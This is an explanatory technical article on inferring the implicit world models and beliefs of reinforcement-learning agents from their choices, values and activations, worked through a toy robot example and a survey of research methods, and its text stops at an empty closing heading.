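# Extracting the implicit world models and beliefs of reinforcement-learning agents

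## What it means for a trained agent to have beliefs about its environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Many agents learn to behave well without a description of how the environment works and without any component designed to predict what happens next. Yet an agent that reliably finds its way to a charging station must have learned something about where its movements lead.

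Researchers have built methods to extract that information from the agent's choices, its estimates of future reward or the activity inside its neural network. The results can explain a puzzling choice, and where the agent's information is wrong, they can help predict failures. But "the agent believes that pushing leads to the store" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

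### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot is in a hall with two rooms off it, a storeroom and a charging room. In the hall, it can either push or wait. Pushing takes it to the storeroom with probability 0.7 and to the charging room with probability 0.3, while waiting keeps it in the hall. It can walk back to the hall from either room.

The hall, the store and the charger are the states $s$ of this environment; push, wait and walk back are the actions $a$. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state $s'$:

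$$P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \text{for example } P(\text{store} \mid \text{hall}, \text{push}) = 0.7.$$

The reward $r(s', g)$ is the number the robot receives on entering state $s'$ when its goal is $g$. If the goal is the store, the reward is 1 when the robot arrives there and 0 anywhere else. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ when its goal is $g$. An agent whose policy takes the goal as an input is goal-conditioned, so one trained network can guide the robot to the store or to the charger. Goals can also be more general than reaching a single place. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses ordered sequences of sub-goals, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) allows any reward function over states as a goal.

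A Q-value is the total future reward that an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_1,g) + \gamma\, r(s_2,g) + \gamma^2 r(s_3,g) + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right].$$

The Bellman equation rewrites this long sum as a single step plus everything after it,

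$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g) \,\big],$$

where $V(s',g)$, the value of a state, is the average Q-value of the actions that the policy would take there. Suppose the robot wants the store, the task ends when it gets there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Pushing succeeds at once with probability 0.7. Otherwise the robot is at the charger, has to walk back and then pushes again, so $Q_{\text{push}} = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times Q_{\text{push}}$, which comes to about 0.925. Waiting merely delays the push by a step and is worth 0.9 × 0.925, or about 0.832. The transition probabilities sit inside the equation, which is why accurate values carry traces of them.

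### Learning with and without a model

If the robot knew those probabilities, it could do the sum above before moving. Model-based reinforcement learning works this way. The agent learns or is given a predictive model of the environment and uses it to compare actions. In model-free learning, the agent learns a policy or values directly from experience, without using a model (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). In Q-learning, a standard model-free method, the robot pushes, sees where it lands, and moves its estimate for pushing a little towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of the place it reached. Over many pushes the estimate settles near 0.925, without the robot ever storing the number 0.7.

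The wider literature uses "world model" loosely, but Richens and colleagues restrict it to an approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. A robot that estimates its chance of reaching the store at 0.65, and is off by 0.05, has a world model in this sense. A record of the current state, however detailed, does not qualify because it omits the effects of actions. A world model is implicit if an investigator can recover it from an agent even though nobody built it in or trained for it. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) uses "implicit" in much this way, for a model that emerges as a by-product of estimating future reward.

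Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need an internal model of their environment. In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a tight loop of sensing and acting with no explicit internal picture. A historical review with the same title quotes his later remark that critics often took him to advocate "absolutely no representation". It also quotes passages on the representation that traditional AI expected, an objective inventory of individual things matched one to one with the world. An agent could lack such an inventory and still carry information about what its actions do. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free agents, which now generalise across many tasks, have largely borne out Brooks's view, but they point to mounting evidence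 that these agents learn implicit models.

So far the robot has always known which room it is in. Under full observation an agent sees the whole state; under partial observation it gets only some signal $o$ that depends on the state, and has to work from its history of observations and actions. Zhu gives the standard treatment. The agent maintains a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it in two steps. It runs the old belief $b$ through the transition function for the action $a$ just taken, and then reweights each state by how well that state accounts for the new observation $o$. The result, once rescaled to sum to 1, is the new belief $b'$:

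$$b'(s') \;\propto\; p(o \mid s') \sum_{s} b(s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Suppose the robot's camera fails just as it pushes. Before any new evidence, it should put 0.7 on the store and 0.3 on the charger. Its microphone then picks up a hum, which has probability 0.9 at the charger and 0.2 in the store. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.27 for the charger and 0.14 for the store, so the charger is now the better guess, at about 0.66. A robot that had swapped the two push probabilities would put 0.91 on the charger after the same hum, because its error about how the world works causes an error in its belief about where it is.

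### How a wrong belief defeats a good goal

An agent's subjective model is the world model it acts on, and its beliefs about the environment are the probabilities that follow from that model. Suppose the robot with the reversed probabilities has its camera back, and its owners want it charged but kept out of the store, where people are stacking shelves. They score its next move +1 for reaching the charger, −1 for entering the store and 0 for staying put. Under the true dynamics, a push has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the robot should wait. Under its subjective model, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so it pushes and ends up in the store 70% of the time.

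This robot's goal is fine, but its owners might still respond by raising the penalty for the store to −3. The robot would then estimate the value of a push as 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it would wait. This corrects the behaviour but not the belief, so the error can return with any other goal that depends on where a push leads.

### Three claims about having a model

Discussions of what agents know often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that an agent behaves as if it had a model of its environment. The second is that its policy or values determine a model, meaning that only one set of transition probabilities fits them. The third is that its activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, encode a model that the network uses to choose actions.

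A robot can behave as if it knew what its actions can do without having a probability for each outcome. Suppose a simple robot in the hall follows a three-line table that tells it to push if its goal is the store, push if its goal is the charger, and wait if its goal is the hall. It behaves as if it knew that pushing can lead to either room. But the table is equally consistent with a 0.7 chance of reaching the store, a 0.2 chance, or any other chance strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine a probability, and the robot doesn't store one internally either.

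The as-if claim comes from the philosophy of mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, which predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what the object ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett applied this to chess computers and, partly in jest, to thermostats, and he held that any system is a believer in the full sense if the stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. He saw that this test might be too easy to pass, since the lectern in his lecture room behaved like a rational agent that wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He ruled the lectern out because everyone already knew it would stay put, so the stance added no predictive power.

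Related theorems in decision theory, in the tradition of Leonard Savage, show that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues object that one can fit such probabilities even to an agent that picks its actions at random, which takes no knowledge of the environment. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) assumes that agents are rational and infers their beliefs from their actions. In its example, a country may have secretly tested an enemy's anthrax vaccine, so the country's decision to buy anthrax is evidence about whether the vaccine works. The method also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities and differs only in what they have observed, which Milch and Koller admit is controversial. This is a severe restriction here,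 because it allows an agent to be ignorant but not to have the robot's reversed odds.

The claim that values determine a model is mathematical. Normally one takes $P$ as given and solves the Bellman equation for $Q$. Letcher and colleagues instead hold the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards fixed and search for a $P$ that satisfies the equation. There may be several, and they treat each as a possible subjective belief of the agent. For example, the value of 0.925 for pushing towards the store fits the true probabilities, but it fits equally well a model in which a push reaches the store with probability of about 0.55 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. Different transition functions that give the same values are called value equivalent. A model is identifiable only when the data and the stated assumptions leave a single candidate. Training on more goals can rule out some candidates,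 and Richens and colleagues prove that a policy competent at enough multi-step goals determines the transition function to within a bounded error. They caution that this result shows that the policy contains a model, but not whether the agent plans with it.

Evidence of use has to come from inside the network. Investigators usually start by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity, such as the position of a piece on a board, from the agent's activations. They then alter the activations that seem to carry the quantity and check whether the agent acts as though the world had changed. Richens and colleagues raise two doubts about this method. It typically recovers a representation of the current state rather than a model of the dynamics. And because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the agent, in the probe or in the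 two jointly. Dennett's own thesis was that talk of beliefs picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he thought was beyond serious doubt. He treated the claim that a matching pattern inside the brain produces the behaviour as a separate empirical hypothesis, with good but not overwhelming reasons behind it.

### Two knowns and an unknown

Recovering a model is one of three related problems. Richens and colleagues frame each problem as finding one of three elements (the environment's dynamics, the agent's goal or its policy) from the other two. The robot whose owners want it charged but out of the store illustrates all three.

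| Procedure | Takes | Finds | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | dynamics, goal | policy | A push reaches the store with probability 0.7 and the scores are +1 and −1, so wait |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | dynamics, policy | goal | The robot waits at those odds, so a visit to the store must cost it at least three-sevenths of what the charger is worth |
| Model recovery | policy, goal | dynamics | The robot waits with scores of +1 and −1, so the probability of the store must be at least 0.5 |

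Planning gives a definite answer here, while the other two give only bounds, because a single choice shows which option the agent ranked higher but not by how much. More choices tighten the bounds if they span different environments when inferring the reward, or different goals when recovering the model. Inverse reinforcement learning can identify a reward function only from optimal behaviour across several environments, and model recovery likewise needs several goals. An investigator who knows neither the goal nor the dynamics can infer even less, because the robot would wait whether it strongly disliked the store or overestimated its chance of ending up there.

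The last row can describe either the real dynamics or the agent's model of them, depending on what the investigator assumes. The robot with the reversed model pushes. If the investigator assumes that it is competent in the real hall, the push implies that the store has a probability of at most 0.5, which is false. If the investigator assumes only that the robot acts well according to its own model, the same inference gives a true statement about that model. Richens and colleagues assume competence in their theorem in order to recover the real environment, but note that the same algorithm returns the agent's own model if one instead assumes consistency with that model.

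### What an investigator can get at

The methods differ in the access they require. The least demanding need only a log of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. Such a log covers only the situations that happened to arise, and often does not record the goal. It is also easy to mistake the outcomes in a log for the agent's expectations. If some seven hundred of a thousand logged pushes ended in the store, that is excellent evidence about the hall, but it is no evidence that the robot expects a push to end in the store, which only its choices could reveal.

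An investigator who can query the policy freely is not limited to the situations that happened to arise. They can place the agent in any state, give it any goal and record the action it picks, so they can design tests that distinguish between hypotheses. Access to Q-values adds a score for every action, including those the agent would never take. The investigator then learns not only that the agent chose to push, but that pushing scored 0.925 against 0.832 for the alternative. Not every agent has Q-values. Proximal policy optimisation, a popular model-free method, trains a policy alongside a critic that estimates only the value of states. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* examines such a critic, from an agent trained in the survival game Crafter, by changing one feature of a state, holding everything else fixed and recording how the estimate changes. The paper concludes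 that the critic forms a world model. Under the stricter definition, that evidence alone does not support the conclusion, because it shows how much the feature affects the critic's estimate, and many different predictions about the next state could produce the same effect.

Activations give the fullest access to an agent's beliefs. The policy is a function of them, so they determine everything the policy determines, and they may also encode knowledge that never affects behaviour because the agent plans badly. But a probe trained on activations fits one agent in one environment and may need retraining when either changes. The query method of Richens and colleagues needs no such fitting and works on any sufficiently competent agent in the class of environments their theorem covers, even one whose weights are private.

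## Inferring an agent's internal model from its recorded choices

An investigator who has only a log of an agent's states and actions can still estimate what the agent expects its actions to do, but must assume what earns the agent reward and how it turns values into choices. Under these assumptions, the investigator can take any candidate model of the environment and calculate how an agent that trusted the model would value each action, and therefore how often it would take each one. The investigator then uses the candidate that makes the logged actions most probable as the estimate of the agent's subjective model.

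### Scoring a belief against the log

The usual choice rule is the softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value times a constant $\beta$:

$$\pi_\phi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_\phi(s,a,g)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\phi(s,a',g)\big)}.$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the candidate model $P_\phi$, and $Q_\phi$ for the Q-values that the Bellman equation yields when $P_\phi$ takes the place of the real transition function. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes to take the highest-valued action every time. The score of a candidate is its log-likelihood, a sum over the logged decisions:

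$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_t \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t).$$

Suppose the robot is back in the hall and only its next move counts. Reaching the store is worth 1, ending up at the charger 0 and waiting 0.5. If the robot believes that a push reaches the store with probability $p$, then pushing is worth $p$ to it. With $\beta = 5$,

$$P(\text{push}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(p - 0.5)}}.$$

A belief of $p = 0.7$ gives pushing an advantage of 0.2, which makes the odds of a push $e^{1}$, or about 2.7 to 1, so the robot pushes 73% of the time. An investigator can invert this calculation to infer that a robot that pushes 73% of the time must hold $p = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{5}\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.7. Scoring a few candidate values of $p$ on a log of 100 decisions, 73 of them pushes, gives the same estimate.

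| Believed chance of reaching the store | Predicted share of pushes | Log-likelihood of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% | −104.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 0.7 | 73% | −58.3 |
| 0.9 | 88% | −66.7 |

A robot with the reversed odds would push only 27% of the time in the same hall, and the method would estimate its belief at 0.3, regardless of where its pushes actually ended up.

Trying candidate values one by one becomes impractical with more than one unknown number, so investigators follow the slope of the score instead. For the robot, the slope is $\beta$ times the difference between the observed and predicted number of pushes. At a starting estimate of $p = 0.5$, the model predicts 50 pushes, but the robot made 73, so the slope is 5 × 23 = 115 and the estimate should rise. It stops rising when the predicted number matches the observed number. With 100 decisions, the estimate has a standard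 error of about 0.045, provided the robot follows the softmax rule.

The number is recoverable only because the robot chooses inconsistently. A robot with a very large $\beta$ would push every time for any belief above 0.5, so one could infer from its log only that its belief was above 0.5. The estimate therefore depends on using the right $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, for example, the same 73% implies a belief of 0.6. This is one of several ways different beliefs can fit the same choices.

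Most tasks last longer than one move, and then each candidate model requires a fresh solution of the Bellman equation across all states before the investigator can score anything. Many methods use a "soft" version of the equation, in which the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

with $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The softmax policy is the optimal one for an agent that wants reward and also gains a little from keeping its actions varied. The resulting Q-values change smoothly as the model changes, so the slope always exists.

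### When the reward is unknown too

Inverse reinforcement learning normally takes the dynamics as known. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, objected that a wrong model of the dynamics corrupts the inferred reward, and that the demonstrator's own model may be wrong as well. They set out to estimate three things from the same log: the reward $R$, the dynamics the agent believes in, $P_A$, and the real dynamics $P$. Each logged step contributes two terms to the score,

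$$\log \pi_{R,\,P_A}(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The agent's choice depends on its reward and its beliefs, while the outcome depends only on the real environment.

Herman and colleagues' algorithm starts from a crude estimate of the dynamics, taken from the transitions in the log. It solves the soft Bellman equation, derives the policy, computes how every Q-value would shift with each parameter, updates all the parameters by gradient ascent and repeats. This makes actions missing from the log informative. If an expert robot never pushes, the log doesn't show where a push leads, but the robot's avoidance of pushing is evidence that a push would not lead to a high-value state. Herman and colleagues reported more accurate rewards and transition models from fewer demonstrations on a synthetic decision problem and a task that tested transfer to new conditions, both with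 artificial agents.

That result concerns the environment more than the agent. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) points out that the framework includes the demonstrator's beliefs, but the overall algorithm and the experiments constrain those beliefs to equal the real dynamics. The experiments therefore could not have revealed a mistaken belief.

Estimating an agent's beliefs when its reward is also unknown brings back the ambiguity between what the agent wants and what it expects. A robot that pushes 73% of the time may think the store is worth 1 and a push succeeds with probability 0.7, or that the store is worth 1.4 and a push succeeds half the time. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate an expert's reward together with its subjective model from a fixed set of demonstrations. They found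 that if one simply maximises the fit, each step raises the reward for what the expert did and also changes the estimated internal dynamics so that the expert's actions lead to better states. They conclude that, without some further constraint, one cannot separate a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics, so they add a prior distribution over how accurate the expert's model is. For the robot, a strong prior in favour of accuracy would select the belief of 0.7, since that is the true probability in the hall. But that result would come from the prior rather than from the robot's choices, and an investigator who is looking for false beliefs has the least reason to assume that the robot's model is accurate.

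### Players who misjudge the physics

Reddy and colleagues took the opposite approach. They assumed that the investigator knows the rewards on a set of training tasks, and let the agent's beliefs differ from reality as much as needed to explain its choices. Others had done this in restricted settings. According to Reddy and colleagues, Golub and colleagues had fitted internal models for the control of brain–machine interfaces, with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and Rafferty and colleagues had identified students' misconceptions in educational games from a fixed list of candidates. Reddy and colleagues wanted a method that could handle continuous states and non-linear dynamics.

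Instead of solving the Bellman equation anew for each candidate, they fit everything at once. Every task $i$ gets its own Q-function, with parameters $\theta_i$, and all tasks share one dynamics model. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

where the first sum runs over the recorded actions and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The first term pushes the Q-functions to explain the choices. The second, weighted by $\rho$, forces those Q-functions to be ones that the shared model could have produced. Where the states are continuous, the method checks the gap only at a random sample of them and uses a model that predicts a single next state for each action.

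Choices recorded on a single task are not enough to identify a person's internal model. If the person has only ever steered towards one target, a model in which every action leads straight to that target explains their choices. Recording choices for several targets rules this out, because a single model has to explain all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that allows a person to believe only in outcomes that some available action could really produce, as if the person had just mixed up which button does what.

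The first tests used simulated users with assigned false beliefs, so that the method's answers could be checked. In a grid of 49 squares, the user's four direction keys did not do what the user thought. The recovered models predicted the user's expectations more accurately as the number of target squares grew. Recovery was much easier when the keys were scrambled the same way everywhere than when the scrambling varied by location, and the mixed-up-buttons prior helped reliably only in the easier case. In a second simulation, the user steered a point that had inertia but believed that the keys set its velocity directly. Without assistance, this user overshot and oscillated around the target. The method recovered each parameter of the false belief, showing that the user assumed no inertia and direct control of velocity.

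They also tested how ignoring a user's false beliefs affects reward learning. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user knows the real dynamics, failed to learn the right reward from a user whose keys had been scrambled, but succeeded when given the recovered beliefs. A variant of the method of Herman and colleagues, which learned the reward and the beliefs together, beat chance but did much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

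Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of nine landing sites served as a separate task, and each player made five recorded attempts per site. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and looked for the mix of settings under which the players' choices would have made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other parameters, and the best fit was a game slower than the real one. This matches how people played: they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. The researchers then built an assistant that computed the result a player would expect from each key press in the slower game, then executed the action that came closest to that result in the real one. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement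 with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The assistant's success shows that the fitted model was useful, but nobody could check it against what the players believed. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly would leave much the same record, and would benefit just as much from an assistant that cut the craft's average speed by 30%. The study offers some indirect support for this reading, since the model fitted to each player's own attempts matched the one fitted to the pooled attempts of earlier players. A shared limit on reaction time would explain that match, but so would a shared illusion about gravity. Reddy and colleagues allow that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The model they found is the one that best explains the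 choices, which may not be the one the players believed. Their method is also limited in scale, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the dynamics for continuous tasks.

### Beliefs that change from moment to moment

The lander's pilot could see the whole state of the game. An agent that sees only part of the state has a belief state as well as a subjective model, and the investigator observes neither. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, treat inferring them as the reverse of planning under partial observation and call the problem an inverse POMDP. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with hidden states.) They assume that the agent acts rationally given its beliefs and knows the task's structure, but may be wrong about the task's parameter values. The investigator sees everything the agent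 sensed and did.

The test case is an animal-like forager with two feeding boxes. Food appears in each box and vanishes at certain rates, and a coloured light on the box is an unreliable sign of whether it holds food. The forager can travel, press a button to open a box, or rest. It updates its belief about each box by the same rule as the robot that had to listen for a hum when its camera failed, but it uses its own estimates of the two rates, which may be wrong.

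Wu and colleagues recover both the beliefs and the rates using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. First, they use the current estimate of the agent's parameters to compute a probability distribution over the beliefs the agent could have held at each moment. Then they adjust the parameters to make the recorded actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeat both steps. They keep the calculation manageable by sorting the forager's degrees of confidence into a limited number of bins.

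Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager whose mistaken beliefs they had set in advance. In one box, for instance, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and vanished with probability 0.05, while the forager assumed 0.20 and 0.10. Its choices followed the softmax rule with the robot's $\beta$ of 5. The method recovered values close to the forager's own from 5,000 time steps, and its moment-by-moment estimates of the forager's beliefs correlated strongly with the actual beliefs. A second forager built from the estimates pressed, travelled and waited about as often as the original. They note that errors in the estimated food rates came with compensating errors in the estimated cost of pressing the button. An agent that expects more food but has a stronger dislike of pressing can press just as often, so similar behaviour does not guarantee that each estimate is right.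 They proposed applying the method to real animals in foraging experiments, but tested it here only on the simulation.

All these methods depend on a hand-written theory of how beliefs and rewards produce actions. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) instead describes ToMnet, a neural network that learns from the behavior of many agents to predict what they will do, without being given their rewards or a choice rule. One part of the network summarizes an agent's character from its past episodes, another summarizes its present mental state from the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action and where it will end up.

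All of the observed agents were artificial. Some were deep reinforcement-learning agents that had memory and could see only a small window of a grid. Each had to step on a marked square and then collect its preferred object, but the objects sometimes swapped places as the agent reached the square. These swaps recreated a version of the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. The agents became much less likely to turn back towards the old location when the swap happened within view, but turned back as before when it happened out of view.

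ToMnet had access to the whole grid, including swaps the agent had missed. It predicted that agents would react to nearby swaps and largely ignore distant ones, though its predictions showed a less sharp limit to the agents' vision than they actually had. The same pattern appeared even when ToMnet was trained without swaps. This is good evidence that it can predict the effects of a false belief, but weaker evidence that it represents that belief, since the rule "distant changes do not alter the next move" would produce much the same predictions.

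To extract explicit beliefs, the researchers had to add an output to the agents that reported where they believed each object was, then train ToMnet to predict those reports from behaviour. The reports did not affect the agents' choices. The researchers doubted that the approach would scale, since it needs access to the beliefs it is meant to infer. It also yields only beliefs about where objects are. ToMnet provides no transition function, so an investigator cannot use it to find out what an agent expects a push to do.

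### Recovering the environment behind the behaviour

The same reasoning can also reveal information about the environment where the agent was trained. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a privacy threat, since a household robot's policy might reveal the floor plan of the house. The attacker in the paper can query the policy but cannot see inside the network, and knows the possible states and actions, the starting conditions and the reward.

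In one attack, the attacker knows only general constraints on floor plans, such as that all free space is connected. The attacker generates random maps that satisfy these constraints, trains a policy on each, and scores each map by the number of states in which its policy chooses the same action as the target's. The attacker then keeps the best maps, combines pairs of good ones into new maps, makes random changes, and repeats the process. This is a rougher form of the likelihood method, with a count of matching actions in place of a probability. On simulated robots that sensed distances in eight directions, Pan and colleagues reported an average recovery rate of 95.83% for agents trained by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly.

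In another attack, the attacker trains several "shadow" policies in each environment on a list of candidates. The attacker then runs every policy in every environment, records the mean and variance of its rewards, and trains a classifier to predict a policy's training environment from these statistics. Pan and colleagues report high accuracy in a driving simulator and in identifying the configurations of simulated robots. They acknowledge that the general problem has no unique answer, which is why their attacks need the constraints and candidate lists.

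Whether this recovers the true dynamics or the agent's own model depends on whether the environment has changed since training. In the original environment, a well-trained agent's model should largely match the true dynamics, but the two differ when the environment changes. Pan and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with obstacles, using a view from above, and then removed every obstacle within the frame. The agent still took the same detour around the missing walls. A map inferred from its behaviour would include those walls, making it wrong about the changed grid but a good account of the agent. Pan and colleagues say that the agent "memorizes" the map, though a memorised list of moves would explain the detour equally well.

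Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, uses recorded states, actions and rewards from groups of agents to train a model that predicts the next state. Ghosh trains the model directly on the recorded outcomes and makes no claim about what the demonstrators believed, so despite the title it is not an implicit world model in the sense used here. The paper tries to keep the model from confusing the agents' intentions with the physics of their environment. In recorded traffic, for example, a car may nearly always accelerate when its neighbour does because both drivers are responding to a green light, and a model can learn the link between the cars but miss the light.

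Ghosh addresses this by making the demonstrators act partly at random. With probability $1-\sigma$ each agent follows its expert policy, and with probability $\sigma$ it takes an action unrelated to its intentions. A statistical procedure then looks for links between variables in the recordings. It discards links within the same time step, which probably reflect shared intent, and uses links across time steps to restrict which inputs the predictive network can use. He tested this in three simulated coordination tasks, in which agents had to open doors in order, avoid collisions, or let each other pass in a narrow corridor.

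More randomness in the agents' actions (higher $\sigma$) produced more accurate causal graphs and better predictions when the agents switched to an adversarial policy, with errors up to a hundred times smaller. Across 1,240 trained models, the correlation between graph accuracy and prediction accuracy disappeared once Ghosh controlled for $\sigma$, and a network with no graph predicted equally well from the same data. The graph helped mainly when agents saw only part of the state or the layout was stretched, and a corrupted graph was worse than none. Random actions did not help when the layout was rearranged. The median ratio of error in the rearranged layout to error in the original rose from 1.9 at the lowest $\sigma$ to 5.3 at the highest, because the extra exploration had covered only the old geometry.

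Injected randomness helps with learning the environment, but it can mislead an investigator trying to infer the agent's beliefs. If someone replaced half of the robot's choices in the hall with coin flips, it would push about 62% of the time instead of 73%. An investigator who applied the softmax rule with $\beta = 5$ to that log would infer a belief of 0.59, although the robot's belief was still 0.7. The investigator would have to include the coin flips in the choice rule to recover the correct belief.

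## What behaviour alone cannot settle

The robot pushed 73% of the time when waiting was worth 0.5 to it, which suggested that it believed a push reaches the store with probability 0.7. But the likelihood method could return that estimate only because the investigator set the store's value to 1 and $\beta$ to 5. Other combinations of belief, value and $\beta$ fit the log equally well.

| Believed chance of reaching the store | Value of the store | $\beta$ | Pushes when waiting is worth 0.5 | Pushes when waiting is worth 0.7 |
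|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 73% | 27% |

Suppose the robot believes that a push reaches the store with probability $p$, values the store at $v$ and waiting at $w$, and gets nothing from the charger. The softmax rule then gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{push})}{P(\text{wait})} = \beta\,(p\,v - w).$$

A push rate of 73% makes the left-hand side about 1. An investigator who knows $w$ still has only one equation with three unknowns. They will infer a lower belief if they assume a higher value for the store, and a belief closer to 0.5 if they assume a more consistent robot.

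Logging more of the same decisions only measures the 73% more precisely. Changing the reward for waiting is more useful, as the last column of the table shows. How sharply the robot's choices change with the reward reveals $\beta$, and the reward at which it pushes half the time equals $pv$. No reward for waiting can separate $p$ from $v$, but the investigator could try to do so by showing the robot a door that always opens into the store. With $\beta$ at 5 and waiting worth 0.5, a robot that values the store at 1 would take the door 92% of the time, and one that values it at 0.875 would take it 87% of the time. This test measures $v$ only if the robot believes that the door always opens into the store, which the investigator has to assume.

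Some differences between agents barely affect their behaviour. Some of the trained agents in *Machine Theory of Mind* could not see the grid, so their favourite object had no influence on where they went. The network that observed them could therefore infer nothing about their preferences beyond its prior. It also barely distinguished agents that saw a 7-by-7 window of squares from agents that saw a 9-by-9 window, because the two kinds behaved so similarly.

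### Unique probabilities and what they assume

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage proved that choices can in principle determine an agent's probabilities. His agent chooses between acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and a state of the world settles everything the agent is unsure about. If the agent's preferences between acts obey Savage's axioms, then exactly one probability distribution over states, paired with one utility function over consequences, represents those preferences as maximising expected utility. (The zero and the unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary.)

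The theorem needs far more data than a log contains. The agent must consistently rank every pair of acts, including acts it will never have the chance to perform. It must also obey the sure-thing principle, which means that when it chooses between two acts, it ignores any states in which both have the same consequence. Even then, the probabilities are unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state.

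Suppose someone offers the robot bets, paid in spare batteries, on where its next push will end up. A robot that puts 0.7 on the store and values a battery equally in both rooms will prefer to bet on the store. So will a robot with the reversed odds, if a battery is worth about 5.4 times as much to it in the store as at the charger, where it has power anyway. The two robots agree on every such bet, because an observer can always replace the probabilities $P$ with some other distribution $Q$ and adjust the utilities to compensate:

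$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(x_s) \;=\; \sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x_s)\right].$$

Here $x_s$ is what the agent receives in state $s$, and the term in square brackets is a state-dependent utility. Savage's theorem gives 0.7 rather than 0.3 because it assumes that a battery is worth the same in every state, but the choices alone don't rule out the other robot.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) drops that condition and proposes axioms that yield both probabilities and state-dependent utilities. The axioms use the preferences the agent would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require these to be consistent with its actual preferences. But the choice of hypothetical distribution is arbitrary, so the resulting probabilities need not be unique, as *On the determination of subjective probability by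 choices* (2000) shows. Another system, by Karni and Schmeidler, guarantees uniqueness.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that second system. It adds preferences between lotteries over whole situations. For example, the robot might have to choose between two coin flips. The first puts it either in the store with a battery or at the charger without one. The second puts it either in the store without a battery or at the charger with one. Because the coin fixes the probabilities, the robot's choice shows in which room a battery matters more to it, and further choices show by how much. The investigator can then work out the beliefs behind the robot's ordinary bets, except for states in which the robot does not care what it gets. Logs of ordinary behaviour do not contain such choices, and an agent trained on one task may have no input for presenting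 them.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

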